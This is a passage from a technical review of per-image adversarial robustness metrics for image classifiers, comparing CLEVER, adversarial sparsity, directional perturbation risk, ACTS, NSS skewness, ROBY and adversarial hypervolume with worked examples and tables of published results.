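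Ian Goodfellow raised this objection in general form in 2018, arguing that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance to an error, so it fails in the same situation as the attacks it was meant to improve on. In an extreme case, a classifier rounds every pixel before processing it, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Every sampled gradient is then zero, the ratio is infinite, and CLEVER returns the radius of the ball, even for an image right next to an error.

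Strictly speaking, this doesn't contradict the theorem, since a function that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. In an extension published the same year, Weng and several co-authors proposed replacing the masking step with a smooth substitute when calculating gradients. This works if the evaluator knows which step masks the gradients and can find a good substitute. If training made the gradients small, there is no such step to replace.

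Sampling can also cause overestimates without any masking. Suppose the parabola classifier receives 150,526 extra inputs that it ignores, making its input as large as a colour photograph. The nearest error is still 0.484 away. But a random point in a ball of radius 5 now has a typical b of 5/388, or about 0.013, because the distance is spread over so many dimensions. The largest gradient among 512,000 samples would have a length of about 1.12, while the true maximum is still 40. Dividing the gap by 1.12 gives about 0.9, almost twice the true distance.

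The fitted upper limit would be higher than 1.12, but it would have to exceed 2.07 before the score fell below the true distance. A statistical test wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem. Weng and colleagues found that the reverse Weibull distribution fitted the maxima well for nearly all images, which supports the choice of distribution but doesn't show that random points ever come near the steep regions an attacker would use.

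### Certified lower bounds

A certified lower bound requires a limit on the slope that holds at every point of the ball, including those nobody sampled. One way to get this limit is to calculate the most that each layer can amplify a change, then multiply these maximums. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and Weng and colleagues note that the result is often very loose. For example, if each of ten layers can at most double a change, the product is 1,024. But the directions that one layer amplifies most may not be those that the next layer amplifies most. If the whole network therefore amplifies no change more than tenfold, the certified distance is about a hundred times smaller than a limit of ten would give.

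Tighter methods existed by 2018, but they worked on few networks. Matthias Hein and Maksym Andriushchenko had derived a formula for a local bound that applied only to networks with one hidden layer. Formal verification, which checks a property for every input in a region, was practical only for very small networks. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues proved a tight l2 guarantee for randomized smoothing, which scales better. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, and it applies to a different classifier, one that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

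The true distance to the nearest error lies between the radius a certificate guarantees and the distance at which an attack finds an error. For the parabola classifier, the best certificate in the table is 0.343 and the line to PGD's endpoint gives 0.515, so the nearest error must be between those distances. A CLEVER score of 0.45 might be closer to the true distance than either number, but it wouldn't narrow the range, because it could be too high or too low.

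### Adversarial sparsity

All these scores estimate a distance, whereas Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, ask how hard it is to find an error at a given distance. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the successful perturbations around every input. A strong attack would find one of the remaining 1%, so robust accuracy would be zero, the same as with no defence.

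Adversarial sparsity measures how much of the perturbation space an attacker must be allowed to search before the attack succeeds. In l2, every perturbation has length ε, and the attacker may use only directions within an angle α of a random direction u. Sparsity is the smallest α, in radians, at which the attack finds an error, averaged over many random choices of u. In l-infinity, every input value moves up or down by ε, and u is a random pattern of ups and downs. The attacker may change this pattern only at the first m values in a random order. Sparsity is then the smallest m at which the attack finds an error, averaged in the same way. A higher score means that errors are harder to find.

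To find α, Olivier and Raj bisect, and at each stage run a version of PGD that returns to the allowed cone after every step. With 100 directions, ten stages and 20 PGD steps, this takes about 20,000 gradient calculations per image. The results vary little with the choice of u, and they put the sampling error of the l2 score at 0.002. They calculate sparsity only for inputs that have an error within the budget. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results, with budgets of 0.5 in l2 and 8/255 in l-infinity:

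| Model | Robust accuracy, l2 | Sparsity, l2 | Robust accuracy, l-infinity | Sparsity, l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| The same, with RICAP | 0% | 0.272 | 0% | 105 |
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, PGD training with augmented data | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |

RICAP, a data augmentation method that trains the network on patchworks of four images, increases both sparsity scores considerably, though not enough for any image to withstand a strong attack. In Olivier and Raj's results, Mixup lowered the l2 score to 0.157 when applied to every image, although they report that CutMix was the only augmentation that failed to increase sparsity.

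Among adversarially trained models, higher robust accuracy often goes with lower sparsity in l-infinity. Olivier and Raj suggest that better training protects the images that were already closest to safe, which leaves the more fragile ones in the average. The same effect makes severity worse when a classifier improves. Two models' sparsity is therefore hard to compare unless both are measured on the same images.

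In l2, sparsity may also contain little that the minimum adversarial distance does not. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r. In high dimensions a random direction u is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. Tilting u by an angle α towards that path gives a perturbation that advances ε sin α along it, so the attack first succeeds when

sin α = r / ε.

If the distances of the vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and ε, the average angle would be π/2 − 1, or 0.571. The adversarially trained models all score between 0.515 and 0.590. The agreement could be a coincidence, but an even spread would explain why models with robust accuracies from 60% to 82% have such similar l2 sparsity.

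The l-infinity scores don't follow the corresponding rule. If the boundary were flat, the attacker would need to control a fraction r/ε of the 3,072 input values, about 1,500 on average. Olivier and Raj found that 200 to 280 were enough, and it is unclear why.

They also used sparsity to re-examine defences that strong attacks had already broken. JPEG compression raised the l-infinity score from 56.8 to 80.9, and spatial smoothing, which blurs the image slightly, raised it to 77.7. Neither raised the l2 score. Olivier and Raj conclude that these defences remove some l-infinity perturbations and don't work through gradient masking alone. This conclusion depends on PGD having useful gradients, because masking could also raise the score by making the attack need more freedom to succeed. They took precautions, such as replacing JPEG with a differentiable version, but these may not remove the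 effect entirely.

Sparsity can also be a misleading measure of how many errors there are. If errors are scattered at random over the possible l-infinity perturbations, halving their number raises the score by roughly one. Olivier and Raj point out that this relation does not hold when errors are concentrated in one part of the space. In their example, a perturbation succeeds whenever it raises one particular pixel value, so half of all perturbations are errors. Half of the random patterns succeed immediately, and the others fail until the attacker gains control of that value, which takes about 1,536 attempts on average. The score would be about 768, far higher than that of any robust model they tested, even though random noise fools the classifier half the time.

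Finally, the score counts only perturbations that use the whole budget. On a ResNet-18 trained for an l2 budget of 0.5, sparsity had a small peak at that budget. Olivier and Raj think training removed errors at the trained distance for some images but left errors at smaller distances, much as FGSM training can.

### Directional perturbation risk

Sparsity measures how far an attacker must turn from a random direction to find an error, whereas Rossolini measures how much random noise an error in an attack's direction can withstand. Let v be the unit vector along the attack's perturbation. The evaluator draws Gaussian noise with mean κv, rescales it to the size of the original perturbation, and adds it to the image. The directional perturbation risk is the probability that the network then misclassifies the image, which Rossolini estimates from 256 draws.

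The number κ sets how closely the noise follows v. At κ = 0 it is ordinary noise with no preferred direction, and as κ grows it approaches the attack itself. In D dimensions, the average cosine of the angle between the noise and v is about

κ / √(D + κ²).

Rossolini uses κ = D^(1/4) as a reference value, describing it as convenient rather than optimal or universal. For a 224 × 224 colour image, κ is about 20 and the cosine between the noise and the attack is 0.05. The noise is then about 20 times better aligned with the attack than typical random noise, but still within three degrees of perpendicular to it.

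These are the results for ResNet-50 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. The last column gives the cosine at which the average risk reaches 25%, calculated from the κ that Rossolini reports.

| Attack | Success rate | Risk at the reference κ | Cosine for 25% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.9% | 0.094 | 0.13 |
| FGSM with momentum, 10 steps | 99.9% | 0.079 | 0.14 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 0.026 | 0.37 |
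| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 0.015 | 0.53 |

The risk around FGSM directions is six times the risk around 20-step PGD directions. FGSM fails to find an error on more images, but its directions tend to point to a wider region of errors, so noise can reach one without following the attack direction closely. PGD almost always finds an error, but often one that disappears unless the perturbation stays close to the attack direction. FGSM had the higher risk on all four ImageNet networks and both CIFAR-10 networks, at every budget and in both norms.

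Rossolini's averages must cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. A ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly a fifth of ImageNet validation images without any attack, and including these would have kept the average risk for PGD far above 0.015.

At the reference κ, the noise stays far from the point that FGSM reaches, so "wider region" needs a qualification. The largest of 150,528 Gaussian values is typically about 4.6 times the standard deviation, so rescaling the noise to make its largest change 4/255 leaves a typical pixel change of about 0.9/255. Only 5% of that lies along v, so the noise moves along the FGSM line about as far as an FGSM step with a budget of 0.044/255. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50 suggest that such a step alone would fool about 11% of the correctly classified images, close to the 9.4% that Rossolini found.

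So the risk at low κ may depend mostly on how quickly the gap closes near the image, which NSS also measures. FGSM chooses its direction to close the gaps quickly near the image, while PGD's final direction also depends on gradients further out. The cosines for 25% risk are better evidence about width, because at that risk level the noise stays closer to the attack direction.

Rossolini also designed an attack to maximise the risk. It averages gradients over ten noisy copies of the image at each of ten steps. On ResNet-50 it reached a risk of 0.106, only slightly more than FGSM reaches with a single gradient, and on ViT-B both reached 0.045.

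Rossolini plotted the risk of individual images at κ = 5 and found that the high-risk images were mostly ones the network had classified with low confidence. Images classified with high confidence had a risk close to zero, even though a worst-case attack could fool them. Low confidence usually means a small gap, so a small step along the attack direction is enough to close it.

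## Which metrics hold up across datasets and architectures

A per-input score helps an evaluator find the fragile images. To compare networks, the evaluator also has to score many images and combine the results into one number. Scoring may take too long on a large dataset. The combined number may rank networks incorrectly even on a single dataset. Or it may rank them correctly on each dataset but mean something different on each, so the evaluator can't compare 1.2 on ImageNet with 1.9 on CIFAR-10. Published metrics often avoid one of these problems but have another.

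### Running times

Wang and colleagues timed ACTS and CLEVER on the same graphics card. These are the average seconds per ImageNet image:

| Network | CLEVER | ACTS, one-step attack | ACTS, multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 331.42 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-50 | 196.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16 | 286.85 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Scoring Inception-v3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 42 minutes with one-step ACTS and 192 days with CLEVER, so Wang and colleagues compared the two scores on only 1,000 images.

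CLEVER is slow because it samples 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class in Weng and colleagues' settings. Wang and colleagues say they followed those settings, which would mean computing at least 1,500 gradients a second on Inception-v3 and 2,600 on ResNet-50. That seems fast for one card, so they may have drawn fewer samples, in which case the full method would be even slower.

CLEVER's score doesn't depend on the attack, so one calculation covers all attacks, while ACTS needs a new calculation for each. But ACTS takes only 0.13 seconds per image, so an evaluator could run it for about 2,500 attacks in the time CLEVER takes.

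### Predicting which images fall

Wang and colleagues also compared how well the two scores separate images on which an attack succeeds from those on which it fails. They again measured the overlap between the two histograms, so a lower percentage is better. The table lists ACTS first and the l-infinity version of CLEVER second. The l2 version was slightly worse in 16 of these 18 comparisons.

| Attack | Network | 0.1/255 | 0.2/255 | 0.3/255 |
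|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Inception-v3 | 1.56 / 13.70 | 2.08 / 15.88 | 5.20 / 17.67 |
| FGSM | ResNet-50 | 2.39 / 13.61 | 7.98 / 15.50 | 9.84 / 17.25 |
| FGSM | VGG-16 | 1.30 / 8.99 | 3.46 / 10.43 | 6.63 / 12.75 |
| PGD | Inception-v3 | 0.91 / 11.01 | 3.25 / 11.27 | 4.81 / 11.78 |
| PGD | ResNet-50 | 0.93 / 12.13 | 5.32 / 12.94 | 6.12 / 12.80 |
| PGD | VGG-16 | 1.30 / 7.68 | 3.03 / 8.70 | 4.61 / 12.17 |

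ACTS does better than CLEVER in every comparison, but its lead shrinks as the noise grows. CLEVER's overlap is 6 to 13 times as large as ACTS's at 0.1/255, but only 1.8 to 3.4 times as large at 0.3/255. The largest noise tested is less than a tenth of the 4/255 budget common on ImageNet, so these results don't show which score would do better at the budgets people normally use.

The evaluation also favours ACTS, which uses the direction of the same attack that then tests it. CLEVER is meant to estimate the distance to the nearest error in any direction. If an image has an error very close by but not on its FGSM line, a correct CLEVER score would be low, but FGSM would fail and the histogram would count the low score as a mistake. CLEVER's overlap was lower under PGD than under FGSM in 17 of 18 comparisons (nine for each version of the score), as expected if part of its apparent error came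 from FGSM missing nearby errors. However, some of the drop comes from changes in the sizes of the two groups.

A fairer test would compare both scores with the shortest distance that several strong minimum-norm attacks can find for each image. It would also replace histogram overlap with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random image that withstands the perturbation has a higher score than a random image that doesn't. Histogram overlap depends on the width of the bars, and if every bar held a single image, the overlap would be zero even for a useless score.

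The two samples probably also differed slightly. On Inception-v3, the percentages are consistent with 769 correctly classified images for ACTS and 781 for CLEVER, but a difference of 12 images is too small to explain gaps this large.

### One number from the shape of a histogram

Agarwal and colleagues proposed to summarise a network's NSS values by their skewness, which measures how lopsided a set of numbers is. It is zero for a symmetric set and positive when most values are low and a few are much higher. Their reasoning is that a fragile network has many scores bunched near zero and therefore a high skewness. For n scores with average x̄, the formula is

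γ = √(n(n − 1)) / (n − 2) × m₃ / m₂^(3/2),

where m₂ is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)² and m₃ is the average of (xᵢ − x̄)³.

Before applying the formula, they discard the scores on one side of a threshold of 5. In the text of their paper they keep the scores below the threshold, but in the explanation under the formula they keep those above it. They must mean the scores below, because they argue that the cap on NSS can take any value above 5 without affecting the result, which is true only if the capped scores are discarded.

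The table lists the networks on each dataset from the highest error to the lowest under the largest noise, with their skewness:

| Dataset | FGSM | FGM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLP1 1.74, MLP2 1.63, LeNet 0.21 | MLP1 2.47, MLP2 1.93, LeNet 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-40 1.658, ResNet-18 0.657, VGG-13 0.656 | DenseNet-40 1.93, VGG-13 0.97, ResNet-18 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 3.66, ResNet-18 2.72, VGG-13 2.27 | DenseNet-40 3.28, ResNet-18 2.67, VGG-13 2.52 |
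| ImageNet | VGG-19 1.20, DenseNet-161 0.71, ResNet-152 0.54, Inception-v3 0.34 | VGG-19 1.21, DenseNet-161 0.71, ResNet-152 0.56, Inception-v3 0.31 |

The skewness falls from left to right in all eight groups, so it ranks the networks in the same order as the largest noise does, even though Agarwal and colleagues calculated it at the smallest noise. Random guessing would give the right order in about one of the eight groups.

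Skewness has only a small advantage over simpler measures. The share of correct answers that the smallest noise overturns orders every pair of networks correctly except ResNet-18 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10 under FGM. On the same dataset under FGSM, the skewness of these two networks differs by only 0.0009. With at most about 8,700 scores per network, the sampling error would be around 0.03 if the scores were normally distributed, so skewness probably orders them correctly by luck.

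Agarwal and colleagues set the threshold "empirically". If they chose it using these same networks, the perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Why skewness fails between datasets

Agarwal and colleagues write that the skewness scores "are not biased to a certain dataset". But under the largest FGM noise, VGG-19 on ImageNet gets a better skewness score than DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10 (1.21 versus 1.93, where lower is better), even though its error rate is almost twice as high (94.35% versus 48.57%).

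The CIFAR and ImageNet tests used the same noise levels, so each of the six CIFAR networks can be compared with each of the four ImageNet networks under both attacks. Skewness identifies the network with the higher error in only 8 of these 48 comparisons, far fewer than the 24 expected from guessing.

One cause is that skewness ignores scale. The scores (1, 1, 1, 4) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 2) both have a skewness of 2.0, though every image in the second set is twice as close to an error. However, the threshold does give skewness some information about scale. Without any, skewness could hardly have ordered the networks so well within each dataset.

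Suppose a network's scores follow an exponential distribution, in which low scores are the most common and higher ones become steadily rarer. Discarding everything above 5 gives:

| Average score before the cut | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewness after the cut | 1.97 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

When most scores are far below 5, the cut removes almost nothing and the long tail remains. When the scores are large, the cut leaves a nearly flat stretch with little skew. So the skewness depends on how large the scores are compared with the threshold. It also stops being informative for very fragile networks, since any average much below 0.5 gives almost exactly 2. (Real scores can have a heavier tail and a higher skewness, as on CIFAR-100.)

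Because NSS is an l2 distance, the same threshold corresponds to a different FGSM budget on each dataset. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a score of 5 corresponds to a budget of about 46/255 on MNIST, 23/255 on CIFAR and 3.3/255 on ImageNet. Taking gradients after the usual pixel normalisation would shrink these budgets but keep the large differences between them. An ImageNet network can therefore have fairly evenly spread scores below 5 and still fail at a fraction of a grey level.

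This explanation predicts that skewness should work across datasets whose images are the same size, and it does. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images both have 3,072 values, and skewness correctly identifies the network with the higher error in all 18 pairs that combine the two datasets. Part of the failure on ImageNet therefore comes from a mismatch between norms. The tests apply equal l-infinity noise, which is seven times as long in l2 on an ImageNet image as on a CIFAR image. Converting every score to an FGSM budget before applying the threshold might help, but Agarwal and colleagues did not try this.

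The skewness would still exclude images above the threshold, so the scores (1, 1, 1, 4) keep their skewness of 2.0 if we add a thousand images with a score of 6. If the image with a score of 4 improves to 6, the three remaining scores are equal and the skewness is undefined. The starting noise also removes the most fragile images, so VGG-19's skewness under FGM describes at most 13% of the ImageNet images.

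### Averages and the images far from any error

The average score has a unit and includes every image, but it can still rank networks in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues averaged ACTS and CLEVER over their test images, and both averages ranked VGG-16 first, Inception-v3 second and ResNet-50 last. They conclude that VGG-16 is the most robust of the three and say that Su and colleagues concluded the same. But in Wang and colleagues' own tests, VGG-16 had the lowest accuracy of the three for every attack and noise level.

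VGG-16 also has the lowest accuracy before any attack, but that doesn't explain the contradiction. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, VGG-16 still classifies 39% correctly under the largest FGSM noise, compared with 46% for ResNet-50 and 56% for Inception-v3.

These survival rates also show roughly how distances along the FGSM direction are distributed. The median distance is the noise level at which half of a network's initially correctly classified images have become misclassified. The first three columns below interpolate linearly between the tested noise levels and are in units of 1/255 in l-infinity. The third column is the average distance, with distances above 0.3 counted as 0.3.

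| Network | 25th percentile | Median | Average, capped at 0.3 | Average ACTS | Average CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.13 | over 0.3 | 0.222 | 3.047 | 0.215 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.206 | 2.558 | 0.126 |
| VGG-16 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.195 | 4.459 | 0.370 |

VGG-16 comes last in the first three columns and first in the other two, probably because a minority of images with very high scores pulls up its averages. Its median of 0.22/255 corresponds to an l2 distance of 0.33, or about 1.5 after normalisation, while its average ACTS is 4.459. The cap on ACTS could also contribute. If Wang and colleagues set it to 100, as Agarwal and colleagues did for NSS, moving 1.5% of images to the cap would add about 1.5 to the average, slightly more than VGG-16's lead over Inception-v3.

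Weng and colleagues also relied on averages, and their CLEVER scores agree only loosely with the average distances of the errors that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. For MobileNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, the two averages agree on which network is more robust in 4 of 9 comparisons (three pairs of networks and three choices of target class), about as many as expected by chance. With random targets, they rank the three networks in exactly opposite orders. The averages cover only 100 images, and the attack may have missed closer errors, so flaws in CLEVER may not explain all of the disagreement. On the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, untargeted CLEVER scores rank 9 of 12 pairs in the same order as the attack distances.

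### Medians, percentiles and caps

A median isn't affected by how far away the most robust images are, but it also doesn't reflect how close the most fragile ones are. The midpoint and edge classifiers for night and day photographs have the same median distance and the same average distance, although the lowest distance is 2 for the midpoint classifier and 0.1 for the edge classifier.

The lowest distance is a poor summary of a large dataset because it depends on a single image. A low percentile, such as the 5th, is a compromise. The 5th percentile is the distance within which 5% of the images reach an error. In a sample of 1,000 images, about 50 lie below it, with a sampling error of about 7, so the measured value could easily be the true 4th or 6th percentile.

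Adversarial error rates and percentiles both come from the curve that plots the share of images fooled against perturbation distance. The error rate is the share fooled at a chosen distance, and the 5th percentile is the distance at which 5% of images are fooled. Percentiles are useful when the chosen distance is too large for error rates to distinguish between networks. If PGD fools two networks on every image at 4/255, their error rates are equal, but their 5th percentiles may be far apart.

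Misclassified images make it harder to compare percentiles of distance across networks. If they count as having a distance of zero, any percentile below the network's validation error is also zero. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, that includes everything up to the 28th. If one leaves them out, each network's percentile describes a different set of images. Using only the images that every network classifies correctly gives all the networks the same set, but those images are fairly easy.

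Another option is to cap the distances before averaging them. With a cap of 2.5, the average is 2.33 for the midpoint classifier and 1.8 for the edge classifier, so the fragile edge classifier now scores lower. This average equals the area under the robustness-perturbation curve up to the cap. It combines results from many budgets without letting very distant images dominate the average, but one still has to choose the cap.

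All these summaries have a unit, so they are easier to compare between datasets than skewness. A median of 0.2/255 in l-infinity is the same amount of change per pixel on any dataset. The median still depends on the dataset as well as the network, because decision boundaries tend to be closer when there are more classes or the classes look more alike.

### Weighting images by difficulty

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, sought a robustness score that stays the same whichever images are used to measure it. They point out that some images lie between two classes and shouldn't be expected to be far from a boundary. A test set with many such images makes any classifier look fragile.

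Their solution is to divide each image's distance r by a measure of how easy the image is,

g(ℓ) = −log(exp(ℓ) − 1),

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and to average the results. Since ℓ is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability p, g(ℓ) equals log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the true class. In a two-class linear classifier, that is exactly the gap between the scores. The distance is the gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient, so r / g(ℓ) is the same for every correctly classified image, and the choice of images no longer matters.

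For deep networks, Giraudon and colleagues claim only that r grows roughly in proportion to g(ℓ). To test this, they sorted 100 images by loss and compared the 50 easiest with the 50 hardest. The average distance on the easy half was about 2.2 times that on the hard half for LeNet-5 on MNIST, and about 2.6 times for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The weighted score differed between the halves by factors of only about 1.2 and 1.3, respectively.

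The distances come from trying up to 5,000 random directions at each length, which greatly overestimates the minimum adversarial distance. If the boundary were flat, the best of 5,000 random directions would reach it at about 15 times the minimum distance on a CIFAR-10 image. An error shared by all images would not affect the comparison between the two halves, but 100 images is a small sample.

A more serious drawback of the weighting is that it makes the score depend on a network's confidence as well as its robustness. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by 10 changes no predictions, so every boundary distance stays the same. In a two-class network, however, g(ℓ) becomes ten times as large and the weighted score falls to a tenth. In one test with 60 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training tripled the average distance, from 2.4 to 7.1, but raised the weighted score sixfold, from 0.25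 to 1.49. Lower confidence after adversarial training could account for the extra increase. NSS, ACTS and CLEVER avoid this problem along any given direction, because rescaling multiplies the gap and the slope by the same factor.

With three or more classes, an image can be correctly classified with a probability below one half, which makes its log-odds and its contribution to the average negative. At a probability just above one half, the log-odds are close to zero and the image gets a very large weight. A few such images in a sample could move the average to almost any value.

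### ROBY, a score without perturbations

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, proposed a metric that needs no attack and no gradients. They take the feature vector that a network computes for each image just before its output layer. For each pair of classes, they calculate

(spread of one class) + (spread of the other) − (distance between their centres),

where the spread is the average distance of a class's images from the class centre. They then normalise the results and average them over all pairs. A lower value means tighter, better-separated classes, which Chen and colleagues expect to be harder to confuse. (One of their equations gives the spread the opposite sign, but their algorithm matches this description.)

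Chen and colleagues tested ROBY on ten architectures using CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The l-infinity version of ROBY had correlations of 0.89, 0.96 and 0.97 with the success rate of l-infinity PGD on the three datasets. ROBY takes about 0.2 seconds per network on 10,000 test images, compared with 16 to 31 seconds for the PGD attack they used as a benchmark. That is plausible because ROBY needs only one forward pass per image.

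On each dataset, both attack success rates and all six statistics that Chen and colleagues report rank the ten networks in exactly the same order. Yet on CIFAR-10, the success rates for ResNet-50 and InceptionV2 are 55.04% and 55.08%, a difference of about four images in 10,000. Sampling error alone should have made the metrics rank some networks this close together differently, so an independent replication would be valuable.

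Adversarial training is a harder test, and ROBY does worse on it. Chen and colleagues retrained all 30 networks on a mixture of clean and PGD images. On clean images, the l2 version of ROBY changed by less than 0.01 for 12 of the networks, although its values range from 0.15 to 0.73 across architectures. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10 it went from 0.2088 to 0.2061, and for MobileNetV2 it got slightly worse. PGD training normally makes networks much more robust, and if it did so here, ROBY barely reflected the improvement.

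That would not be surprising, because feature vectors of clean images show how well separated the classes are but not how quickly a change in the pixels can close that separation. ROBY therefore measures something like NSS's gap but not its closing speed.

ROBY values can't be compared across datasets either. MobileNetV1 on Fashion-MNIST has a lower ROBY value than MobileNetV2 on MNIST (0.206 against 0.256), but PGD succeeds on 80% of MobileNetV1's images and only 66% of MobileNetV2's. Chen and colleagues used the same PGD budget on both datasets, and the images are the same size, so neither budget nor image size can explain the mismatch.

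### Adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues, in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, measure how much confidence in the right answer remains as an attack grows stronger. For each image they run attacks at ten evenly spaced budgets, record the lowest confidence found at each, and add up the area under the resulting curve. They call this area the adversarial hypervolume. With m classes and a probability p for the true class, the confidence is

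1 + log(p) / log(m),

which is 1 when the network is certain of the right answer and 0 when p is no better than an equal split between the classes. Negative values count as zero.

Replacing the confidence with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one would make the area equal the capped average distance described above. Using confidence adds information about how narrowly an image survives, but it also means that multiplying all the class scores by a constant changes the hypervolume, as it changes the weighted score of Giraudon and colleagues.

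Ranking models by hypervolume instead of accuracy under attack changes the order substantially. Guo and colleagues tested eleven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models under l-infinity attacks, and the two metrics put 37 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. The model with the highest accuracy under attack, 72.35%, came seventh by hypervolume, while one with 60.27% came second. Guo and colleagues also trained a model with a method meant to improve robustness at every budget. Under l2 attacks, it had the highest accuracy of the eleven models tested but came eighth by hypervolume. The researchers suggest that lower confidence might be a sign of greater robustness, so it is unclear whether a higher hypervolume is better.

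The values also may not be comparable within the paper. An undefended network with 94.78% clean accuracy has an l2 hypervolume of 0.2127 in one table, but what appears to be the same network has a value of 0.0009 in the table where Guo and colleagues test defences that alter the input image.

### What each metric was tested on

Most tests of these metrics used convolutional networks, and the main NSS and ACTS experiments include no Transformers. In Rossolini's tests at 4/255, FGSM greatly exaggerated how much more robust the Transformer ViT-B is than ResNet-50. A score that measures only along the FGSM direction would probably exaggerate this difference too.

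Newer work by Rossolini, Scionis and colleagues, and Hesse and colleagues covers more architectures but also requires more computation.

| Metric | Quantity estimated | Cost | Datasets | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | Boundary distance along one direction | A few passes per image | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | 13 convolutional or fully connected networks |
| Skewness of NSS | Shape of the NSS distribution below 5 | NSS for every image | As for NSS | As for NSS |
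| ACTS | As NSS, or path length for multi-step attacks | 0.04 to 0.13 seconds per image | ImageNet | Inception-v3, ResNet-50, VGG-16 |
| CLEVER | Lower bound on the minimum adversarial distance, without a guarantee | 196 to 331 seconds per image | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Small networks, MobileNet, Inception-v3, ResNet-50, VGG-16 |
| Difficulty-weighted distance | Distance per unit of log-odds | Up to 5,000 forward passes per length tried | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and a few others |
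| ROBY | Separation of classes in feature space | About one forward pass per image | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Ten convolutional architectures and some small networks |
| Adversarial hypervolume | Remaining confidence, averaged over budgets | Attacks at ten budgets | CIFAR-10 | ResNets and WideResNets |
| Directional perturbation risk (2026) | Chance of error under noise that leans towards an attack | One attack and 256 forward passes per noise setting | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Six networks, including ViT-B |
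| Minimum-norm attack ensembles (2026) | Upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance | Up to 12,000 passes per image | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | 30 robust models |
| Relative robustness (2025) | Accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy | One attack at one budget | ImageNet | 326 models, including Transformers |
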